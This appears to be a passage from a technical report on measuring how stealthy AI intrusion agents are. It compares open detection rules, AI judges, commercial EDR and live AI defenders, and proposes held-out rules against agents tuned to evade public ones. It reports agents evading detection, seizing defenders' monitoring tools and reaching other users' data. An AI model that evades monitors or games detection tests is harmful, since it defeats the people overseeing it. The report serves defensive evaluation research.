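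Something other than fitting could also explain the gap. Public rules that look for familiar tools could miss an agent that builds its own, as the agents in Zero Energy did, even if its model had never seen a detection rule. If the held-out rules looked for the underlying behaviour instead, they would catch it and produce the same kind of gap. Subtracting the script's 5 points is also correct only if the script carries out the same implementations as the agent.

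### Newer rules and three sets of instructions

Rules published after the model's training cutoff are easy to use as held-out rules, because the model can't have learned them in its original training. But an agent with internet access could find them, and developers could tune against them. Many new rules also concern new threats. For example, SigmaHQ's rules for the compromised Axios package are useless in a range that doesn't include the package. Revised versions of old rules are more likely to address the same behaviours, but much of each rule's condition may be unchanged.

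If the laboratory stores the telemetry, it can make this check stronger by waiting a few months and applying rules published after the test, which neither the agent nor its developers could have read before the run. The drawbacks are the delay and perhaps a shortage of new rules that could match anything the agent did.

To find out how a gap arose, the laboratory can run the agent with three different sets of instructions. The first does not mention monitoring. The second mentions that defenders are monitoring the network, and the third also names the rule sets. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of runs. For Agent W, the invented results might be:

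| Instructions | Public rules | Held-out rules | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring not mentioned | 45% | 50% | 0 points |
| Monitoring mentioned | 35% | 40% | 0 points |
| Rule sets named | 20% | 45% | 20 points |

When the instructions mention monitoring, both rates fall by 10 points, which suggests the agent is more careful in general. Naming the rule sets lowers the public rate by another 15 points, but the held-out rate rises by 5. The agent is then better at avoiding the named rules and, if anything, slightly easier for other rules to detect.

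This pattern would suggest that the agent remembered the rules or looked them up after reading their names, and its command record should show whether it looked them up. An agent that developers had tuned against the public rules might show an excess gap under all three conditions, because it would avoid triggering those rules by default. A model that had learned the rules in training and used them without prompting might show the same result. The three conditions can't separate these two cases, but a comparison with the same model before tuning could.

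### Where could held-out rules come from?

A laboratory could get held-out rules by borrowing private ones that commercial SOCs write for their customers, or by paying detection engineers to write new ones. The SOC rules have already worked on real networks, but the people who wrote them know the public sets and may have copied from them. Paid collections such as ET Pro are only partly held out, since any developer can subscribe.

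AI models could write rules more cheaply, but the quality is uneven. On Chakraborty and colleagues' benchmark, CTI-REALM, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, with a reward of 0.637 out of 1 (95% interval 0.562 to 0.712). Intermediate work, such as finding the right threat report and logs, accounts for 35% of the available reward, and the finished rules account for 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.372 of the 0.65 available for the rules, or about 57%. That part combines the accuracy of a search query with an AI judge's opinion of a Sigma rule, so neither the total reward nor the 57% is the share of attacks the rules detected.

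The average reward across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where every task was hard. Newer models would probably do better. For now, an experienced person should check each AI-written rule before the laboratory runs the usual known-answer tests on it.

Rules written in the CTI-REALM set-up would not be independent of the public ones either, because the agents could search existing Sigma rules and some of their source reports came from Splunk's security content. A laboratory can remove these resources, but the model may still reproduce rules from its training data. If the laboratory uses a commercial model, it also sends its secret rules to a company whose agents it may later test. A small model that runs on the laboratory's own computers, such as Davaslioglu and Kompella's Sigma-Hunter, avoids this disclosure.

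Automated variants of existing rules are a third source. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues' program, ARMS, starts with a public Sigma rule and looks for related attack techniques that belong to the same ATT&CK family, have similar descriptions, or require the same conditions on the target. It removes those that don't apply to the organisation's systems, then has a language model write a rule for each remaining technique, using a public scripted attack as a guide.

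ARMS produced 168 to 179 variants from 50 public rules, depending on the language model. An assessment by a security practitioner and AI judges found 88.8% to 95.9% of the variants valid. In a small test with one Windows victim machine, at least 94.1% of the applicable rules detected the simulated attack.

These variants are only partly suitable as held-out rules. By design, they cover neighbouring techniques, but this check needs rules that cover the same behaviour. They also rely on scripts from Atomic Red Team. If the laboratory builds its scripted control from the same collection, the variants will match the control unusually well. The control's gap will then be too large, and subtracting it could hide real fitting by the agent.

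### Keeping related rules on one side

Held-out rules stop being useful if they are close copies of rules the developers used for tuning. Davaslioglu and Kompella faced a similar problem when they trained and tested Sigma-Hunter. They turned their Sigma rules into 7,663 examples, and one rule might produce both a request to write the rule and a request to explain it. If they had divided the examples at random, the model could have been trained on a rule's explanation and then tested on writing the same rule.

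Davaslioglu and Kompella therefore assigned each rule to training, validation or testing before creating any examples from it, so no rule appears in more than one group. They acknowledge that closely related rules could still end up in different groups. About 80% of the examples were for training, and the rest were split equally between validation and testing.

A laboratory that holds back part of its own rule collection should first sort the rules into families, grouping translations of one rule for different SIEMs, successive versions of a rule, and rules that search for nearly the same text. Each family should be either entirely public or entirely held out. Two rules for the same behaviour can be split between the public and held-out sets only if they check different traces of it. Otherwise, an agent that has fitted the public rule will probably avoid the held-out one too, and the excess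 gap will be close to zero despite the fitting.

If a laboratory holds back rules that are already public, this protects only against tuning, and only if the developers don't know which rules it chose. The model may still have seen all of them in training.

### Giving more weight to robust rules

Another way to discourage fitting is to give less credit for avoiding rules that are easy to avoid. Summiting the Pyramid, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project on robust detection, has a five-level scale for this. According to Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables*, a rule's level is the lowest one at which an attacker could evade it and still succeed. At level 1, this takes only a quick and cheap change, while at level 5 the attacker has to make a costly change to the way the attack works. The levels in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid*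 are, in plain terms:

| Level | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values, such as the fingerprint of one exact file |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings, or something outside the defender's boundary |
| 3 | A tool that is already there, or something inside the boundary |
| 4 | Something essential to some implementations of the technique |
| 5 | Something essential to the whole technique or sub-technique |

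A second dimension describes where the data comes from, for example an application or the core of the operating system. For network rules, it separates traffic content from headers.

A simple weighted alert rate would add up the levels of the alerted steps and divide by the maximum possible total. If several rules match one step, the highest level counts:

weighted rate = sum of levels for alerted steps / (5 × all attack steps)

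Suppose an early version of Agent W takes 20 steps, and ten of them trigger alerts, six from level 1 rules and four from level 4 rules. The later version avoids the six level 1 alerts but still triggers the four level 4 alerts.

| | Plain alert rate | Weighted alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 10/20 = 50% | (6 × 1 + 4 × 4)/100 = 22% |
| Later version | 4/20 = 20% | (4 × 4)/100 = 16% |

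The plain rate falls by 30 points and the weighted rate by only 6, so a developer would gain much less from fitting the weakest rules under the weighted rate.

The weights are arbitrary, because the scale ranks rules without showing that a level 4 rule is four times as robust as a level 1 rule. The scale also doesn't measure quality, so a level 5 rule may raise many false alarms or contain a mistake that stops it from working. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) reports that Sigma's collection now has a flag for these scores, but the laboratory would have to score any unflagged rules itself. It should score them before the test and publish the unweighted rate beside the weighted one.

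### Do secret rules defeat the purpose?

Held-out rules lack the first property required of a reference detector, which is that others can inspect it. The laboratory could even choose these rules after the test to get the result it wanted.

Much of this loss can be temporary. Before the test, the laboratory can publish a checksum of the held-out rules, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the files. It can also publish the number of rules, the behaviours they address and their benign baseline. After the test, it releases the rules so that readers can confirm the checksum and apply the rules to the stored telemetry. Rules that SigmaHQ or Proofpoint publishes after the run do not need to be kept secret.

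Each time the laboratory releases its rules, it must pay for new ones for the next round. If it keeps them secret for longer, it should report only totals and limit how often a developer can submit an agent. Otherwise, the developer can learn about the hidden rules by watching how the score changes. An organisation that does not build the agents should hold the rules, and it could let an independent reviewer read them in confidence.

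The public rules should still provide the main score, with the held-out rules as a check on it. Laboratories with different secret rules can't compare their held-out alert rates directly, and they can compare excess gaps only roughly, because each gap depends on the laboratory's own rules and control.

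## Do rule alerts agree with AI judges, commercial products and live defenders?

No published study appears to have compared open detection rules with AI judges, commercial products or live defenders on the same attacks by an AI agent, although one could have gone unnoticed in such a new field. The studies that use these alternatives give testers reason not to assume agreement, because each defines "detected" differently. In *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), for example, an AI attacker and an AI defender took turns on a small Windows network, and a third AI decided who had won each round.

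| Detector | What it reads | When the agent counts as detected | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference detector | Stored logs and traffic | An event meets a rule's condition | Nothing |
| AI judges (Dawson and Wood) | The full record of the agent's actions | Two of three judges find a failure of stealth | Nothing |
| AI defender (Zheng and Zhu) | Windows logs, after each round | An AI judge finds the defender's evidence convincing | The agent loses what it gained in that round |
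| AI defender (Balassone and colleagues) | Alerts and logs, during the attack | The first alert, log entry or response | The defender tries to shut the agent out |
| Commercial product (Prinos and Brush) | Activity on each machine and account | The product records a detection or a block | The product may restrict the account |

### What AI judges see

Dawson and Wood built the 14 small tasks in StealthBench from 11 real cases in which security-testing agents had found a genuine weakness but handled it carelessly. Each task is a vulnerable web application with a careful and a careless route to a hidden string. The agents' instructions did not mention stealth, so the results show how they behave by default.

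Eight models attempted the tasks. The plan was five runs per model and task, or 560 in total, but repeats to replace failed runs brought the number of usable runs to 771. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) then read every command and its output, along with a description of what would count as a failure in that task, and decided by majority vote.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving the task without failing on stealth in 53.8% of its runs. Across all models, 43.8% of runs were stealthy successes, and another 24.5% were successes that the judges considered careless.

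Even Opus 4.8's score of 53.8% is somewhat inflated, because it had ten runs on each of the seven tasks where it had stealthy successes but only five to nine on each of the seven where it had none. Weighting every task equally would lower the score to 45%. The choice of tasks affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. Every run on one task was a stealthy success, while no model had any on four other tasks.

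The test equipment may also have encouraged carelessness. It stopped each command after 30 seconds, but some applications required a 60-second pause after too many requests. The careful route needed no pause, but an agent that had already sent too many requests could not easily wait that long.

The judges agreed well with one another. They were unanimous on 677 of 770 runs (87.9%), and each pair agreed on 90% to 94%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.834. The verdicts they agreed on could still be wrong. No human experts checked them, and all three judges were also among the eight models tested. Dawson and Wood acknowledge that the judges may share blind spots.

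The judges also looked for several things that public detection rules would rarely see:

| Failure of stealth | Could public rules detect it? |
|---|---|
| Leaking a discovered password or key | Rarely, and only if it appears in readable traffic or a log |
| Damaging other people's data or accounts | Rarely, because the evidence is in the application's own logs |
| Setting off defences with too many requests | Often, with rules that count requests or failed logins |
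| Leaving identifying marks in requests | Yes, if the mark is the name of a known tool |
| Mixing private notes into reports | No |
| Taking unnecessary actions | Sometimes, since each extra action may match a rule |

In one task, the agent could prove that it had found a weakness by changing an application's list of users. The judges passed an agent that added a harmless test user and failed one that altered and then deleted the existing users. Their verdicts depended on which accounts the agent was entitled to change. A rule that detects changes to the list doesn't have that information, so it could match both agents.

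StealthBench had no detector, so the judges could only estimate what a defender would notice. They might fail an agent for an action that no machine logged, or pass an agent whose ordinary-looking command matches a well-known rule. Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with EDR products to future work.

AI judges are nearly as convenient as rules in other respects. The verdicts cost $62.30 in total, or about 8 cents a run, and a laboratory can apply judges to old records. Judges are harder to keep unchanged than rules, because OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol.

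### Why four rules are not a reference detector

Zheng and Zhu tested attackers in five scenarios on Windows servers. After each round, the AI defender read the last minute of records from Microsoft's Sysmon and decided whether an intrusion had taken place. An AI judge compared the defender's evidence with what the attacker had done and scored it out of 100. If the score was 75 or more, the attacker's gains from that round did not count, and the judge told the attacker why it had lost.

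The defender had three tiers of strength. The results below are for Zheng and Zhu's own attacker, with 100 runs per tier.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Attack mixed with ordinary activity | Attack only | Attack only |
| Detection rules | None | Four | Four |
| Information about the attacker | None | None | Its likely techniques and earlier detections |
| Successful attacks | 94% | 77% | 52% |
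| Rounds correctly detected | 3.3% | 31.4% | 49.1% |
| Rounds with a false alert | 47.8% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The figures show that a better-informed defender makes a large difference, but they provide little evidence about the rules. Tier 2 adds the rules and removes the ordinary activity at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement over tier 1. An AI model also makes the final decision in every tier, and the published results don't include how often the rules matched. The model ran at a setting that allows its answers to vary, so the same logs might produce a different verdict on another run.

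The four rules cover unusual program starts, changes that let software survive a restart, new program files in sensitive folders, and connections to unusual ports. None covers logins, Linux, cloud services or the content of network traffic. The rules ran only on logs without ordinary activity, so the 3.8% can't serve as a baseline for benign activity.

Zheng and Zhu claim that a detector using only Sigma rules would detect as many rounds as tier 2, though with more false alerts. They reason that public collections cover more behaviour than four rules do. They did not test this, and a broad collection may still miss the actions an agent takes. Running a Sigma snapshot over the Sysmon records from the same rounds would show whether the claim holds for these scenarios.

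The study's comparison with other attackers shows a problem with using success against a live defender to measure stealth. In tier 2, the defender detected Zheng and Zhu's attacker in 31.4% of rounds and Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, in about 32%. Yet Zheng and Zhu's attacker succeeded in 77% of its runs and Claude Code in 63%. Since the detection rates were almost equal, the difference in success probably came from how well each attacker recovered after detection. Recovery is an important skill for an intruder, but a stealth score should not include it.

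Aurora, a system that plans its whole attack in advance, had the opposite result. It succeeded in 84% of runs in tier 1, 20% in tier 2 and none in tier 3. The tier 2 defender detected about 72% of Aurora's rounds, more than twice the rate for the two adaptive attackers.

### What a live AI defender adds

Balassone and colleagues gave the AI defender more freedom. In a simulated network, it had Wazuh, the forensic tool Velociraptor and a central store of logs. It had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker started, and could then change passwords, block addresses and isolate services. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in all 20 experiments, imitating five known state-backed groups. As each group, it attacked two networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military scenario, and faced two defender models on each.

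The outcome depended on the network. The attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten company experiments. All ten military experiments ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, mainly because the network's internal barriers kept the attackers near its edge.

Stealth was the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first "detection event", which could be an alert, a log entry or a response. Thirteen experiments have a detection time, ranging from 8 minutes to about 2 hours. The paper's text says that three attackers were never detected, but its table lists four. The remaining three experiments have no detection time because they broke down, ended early or reached a stalemate.

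This definition mixes events that may be hours apart. If one experiment measures the time to an alert and another measures the time to a response, the difference between their results may have nothing to do with the attacker.

A result of "never detected" is just as hard to interpret. In one military experiment, the attacker guessed passwords more than 80,000 times, and the defender, a model with about 30 billion parameters called alias2-mini, did not notice. When an attacker imitating the same group attacked the same network with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, Wazuh's alerts exposed it after about 23 minutes. The first attacker was therefore probably noisy but faced a weak defender. A reference detector with a rule for repeated failed logins would have given that attacker a very different score.

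The damage also depended on the defender. On the company network, the same attacking model compromised an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended it and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. Some defenders locked themselves out with their own security changes.

Fast detection did not guarantee a good outcome. The attacker detected after 8 minutes still compromised all 12 machines it could reach, including the defender's own. Another took over the company's whole Windows domain in 84 minutes without being noticed. On the military network, some attackers went undetected for more than half an hour but compromised nothing. Balassone and colleagues found that the most effective defence was changing the security tools' preset passwords before the attack.

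In eight of the ten company experiments, the attackers gained control of one of the defenders' monitoring tools, which is another reason to copy telemetry out of the range during the attack.

### A commercial product that changed in two days

Prinos and Brush used NodeZero, a commercial program that carries out attacks automatically, to run 20 attacks in nine days on a network of eight machines. Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines EDR with monitoring of accounts and other services, protected the network.

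Defender XDR can automatically stop an account it flags as suspicious from opening shared files or connecting to other machines. Prinos and Brush counted 111 of these blocking events during an attack on 18 May 2026 and 991 two days later, with the same settings on the same network. The later logs also showed new types of blocking that nobody had switched on.

Some of the increase may have come from leftover alerts, which raise a machine's risk level and make Defender XDR quicker to intervene. Halfway through the study, Prinos and Brush therefore began clearing old alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting risk levels between runs. The next two attacks under the standard settings produced only 2 and 71 blocking events.

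But Defender XDR was still inconsistent after the cleanup. The study tested AI agents that choose the product's settings. In the last pair of trials, one of these agents made no effective change, yet blocking events rose from 71 in one attack to 924 in the next. NodeZero doesn't always follow the same route, which may explain part of the rise. The study can't separate the effects of changes in the product, leftover alerts and differences between attacks.

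If a laboratory had tested one intrusion agent on 18 May and another on 20 May, the second would have seemed about nine times as noisy even if both had behaved identically. Using the same snapshot of open rules for both tests would avoid this problem.

The product's logs were also hard to interpret. NodeZero tried to extract passwords 370 times, and Defender XDR's rule against this raised 55 alerts. This doesn't mean the rule detected 15% of the attempts, because none of the alerts came within a minute of a matching attempt, and most of them named ordinary Windows processes. Microsoft also limits these records to one per process per hour, so a tester can't tell from the logs how many attempts the rule caught. With open rules and stored telemetry, a tester could look up the rule's condition and check every attempt against it.

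### Do open rules represent what large firms run?

Prinos and Brush instead argue from their results that tests with open, rule-based tools leave out the automated decision-making that now matters most in commercial products. The six vendors that the research company Gartner ranks as leaders have 57.7% of the enterprise market for endpoint protection, so many large firms run products of this kind. An agent could trigger none of the public rules and still have its account disabled by Defender XDR within minutes.

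Their figures seem to support them. In the 16 attacks that followed a change of settings, the rules chosen by the AI agents accounted for 51 of 4,758 recorded blocks, or about 1%, and the autonomous part of the product made the rest.

That 1% probably understates the rules' contribution, because Microsoft's hourly limit applies to the rule events but not to the autonomous blocks. In addition, nearly all the autonomous blocks concerned one user account, so hundreds of them may have followed from a single decision to restrict it. Counting decisions instead of blocks would give the rules a larger share, although the published figures don't show how much larger.

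Prinos and Brush also had to make their test of a real product less realistic so that they could compare results. They switched off Defender XDR's cloud-based protection, which many firms leave on, because Microsoft can change it at any time. Laboratories make a similar trade-off when they freeze a set of open rules.

The study covers one product, one network and one attacker, and both authors work for Horizon3.ai, the company that makes NodeZero. These limits don't make their argument wrong. A test against a particular firm's product is better evidence of whether that firm would stop an agent than any count of Sigma alerts. But a laboratory that wants to know whether this year's agent is easier to detect than last year's needs a detector that hasn't changed.

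There is also no single commercial standard that open rules fail to meet. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AI agents attacked a test copy of the institute's research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model combined five separate steps to do so, for less than £150.

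The platform had the same defences as the version AISI's staff use. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

The agent would have looked perfectly stealthy in a report based only on the first system. AISI doesn't name either product, say what rules they used, or say that it asked the agent to hide. It also gives no counts of actions or alerts, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from the exercise. Still, the exercise is a real example of two detectors giving opposite results for the same activity.

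### From an alert to a response

Even the right alert may not lead to a response. SANS, a company that trains security staff, describes an AI agent's four-day attack on a real company that had its own security team. The defenders later said, "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." According to SANS, the agent worked slowly along several paths, and no single event was serious enough to page anyone.

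This account is second-hand, and SANS uses it to promote its courses. It omits the company's name and the number of alerts. But the failure is plausible, because SOC staff can't investigate everything. The opposite can also happen: a single alert exposed an attack at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre.

Several things have to happen between an alert and an effective response:

1. The alert reaches a person or a program that can act on it.
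2. Somebody looks at it before the attack is over.
3. They recognise it as part of an attack.
4. They choose an action that would stop the attacker, and it works.

A reference detector measures none of these steps. In the company SANS describes, the process seems to have failed at the second or third. In Balassone and colleagues' fastest detection, the defender noticed the attacker but could not stop it. Both attacks would count as "alerted" in a stealth score.

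A laboratory can get a little closer to a human response without hiring analysts by applying a fixed paging policy to its stored alerts. For example, if an attack triggers six different medium-severity rules on one server within an hour, a policy of paging the on-call analyst only for critical alerts would not send a page, but a policy of paging whenever five different rules match on the same machine within an hour would. Uetz and colleagues' results support the second kind of policy, since counting different rules picked out attacks much better than severity did.

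The laboratory should run the same policy on its benign baseline. If the policy would page someone three times every night without an attack, a real security team would soon change it or ignore it. A report could then give the share of attacks that would have led to a page and the number of false pages per week. This measure is repeatable because the policy is part of the snapshot, but it does not show what the person would do after being paged.

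### An experiment on the same runs

Researchers have already compared several detectors on the same attacks when the attackers were not AI agents. Landauer and colleagues ran Suricata and Wazuh against scripted attacks, and Kern and colleagues ran open and commercial products against human teams. A similar experiment with intrusion agents could work as follows:

1. Run at least five different agents, 20 times each, on a network with simulated employees and full logging. Mix the agents in random order, so that a change in a commercial product doesn't affect only one of them.
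2. Install a commercial EDR product that records detections but does not respond. Otherwise it would cut some attacks short, and the other detectors would have less to find. Defender XDR has a setting that turns off automated responses.
3. List each agent's attack steps without looking at the alerts.
4. Apply a frozen snapshot of the open rules to the stored telemetry, and match the alerts from the rules and the product to the steps.
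5. Ask AI judges which steps a defender would notice. The judges should come from model families that are not in the test, and human experts should check a sample of their answers.
6. Show the alerts to experienced analysts, mixed with shifts in which no attack took place, and record what they escalate and when.
7. Repeat some of the runs with automated responses switched on, to see how much the agents' behaviour changes.

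The calibration script should run at the start, in the middle and at the end, to reveal any change in the commercial product.

The simplest comparison is whether two detectors agree on each step. Here is an invented result for 200 steps:

| | Judges expected detection | Judges did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rules raised an alert | 40 | 20 |
| Rules raised no alert | 50 | 90 |

The rules and the judges agree on 130 steps, or 65%. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. The rules raised alerts on 30% of steps and the judges expected detection on 45%, so two unrelated detectors with these rates would agree on 52% of steps (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Cohen's kappa, the version of the measure for two raters, corrects for this:

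kappa = (0.65 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.27

This is far below the 0.834 that StealthBench's judges reached among themselves. The disagreements are worth reading one by one. Some of the 50 steps that only the judges flagged may have left no telemetry, while others may reveal missing rules. The 20 that only the rules flagged may be actions that look harmless in the agent's record but stand out in a log.

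For a shared detector, agreement on how the agents rank matters more than agreement on single steps. The open rules might catch only half as many steps as the commercial product and still rank all five agents in the same order. Their detection rates would be too low, but they would still show which agents are stealthier. Two detectors could also agree on nine steps out of ten and rank the agents differently, if the steps they disagree on are the ones that separate one agent from another.

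Five agents are a sensible minimum for this comparison, because two unrelated detectors would rank three agents in the same order by chance one time in six, but five agents only one time in 120. The first 100 runs would cost about $17,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, not counting the analysts' time or the commercial licence.
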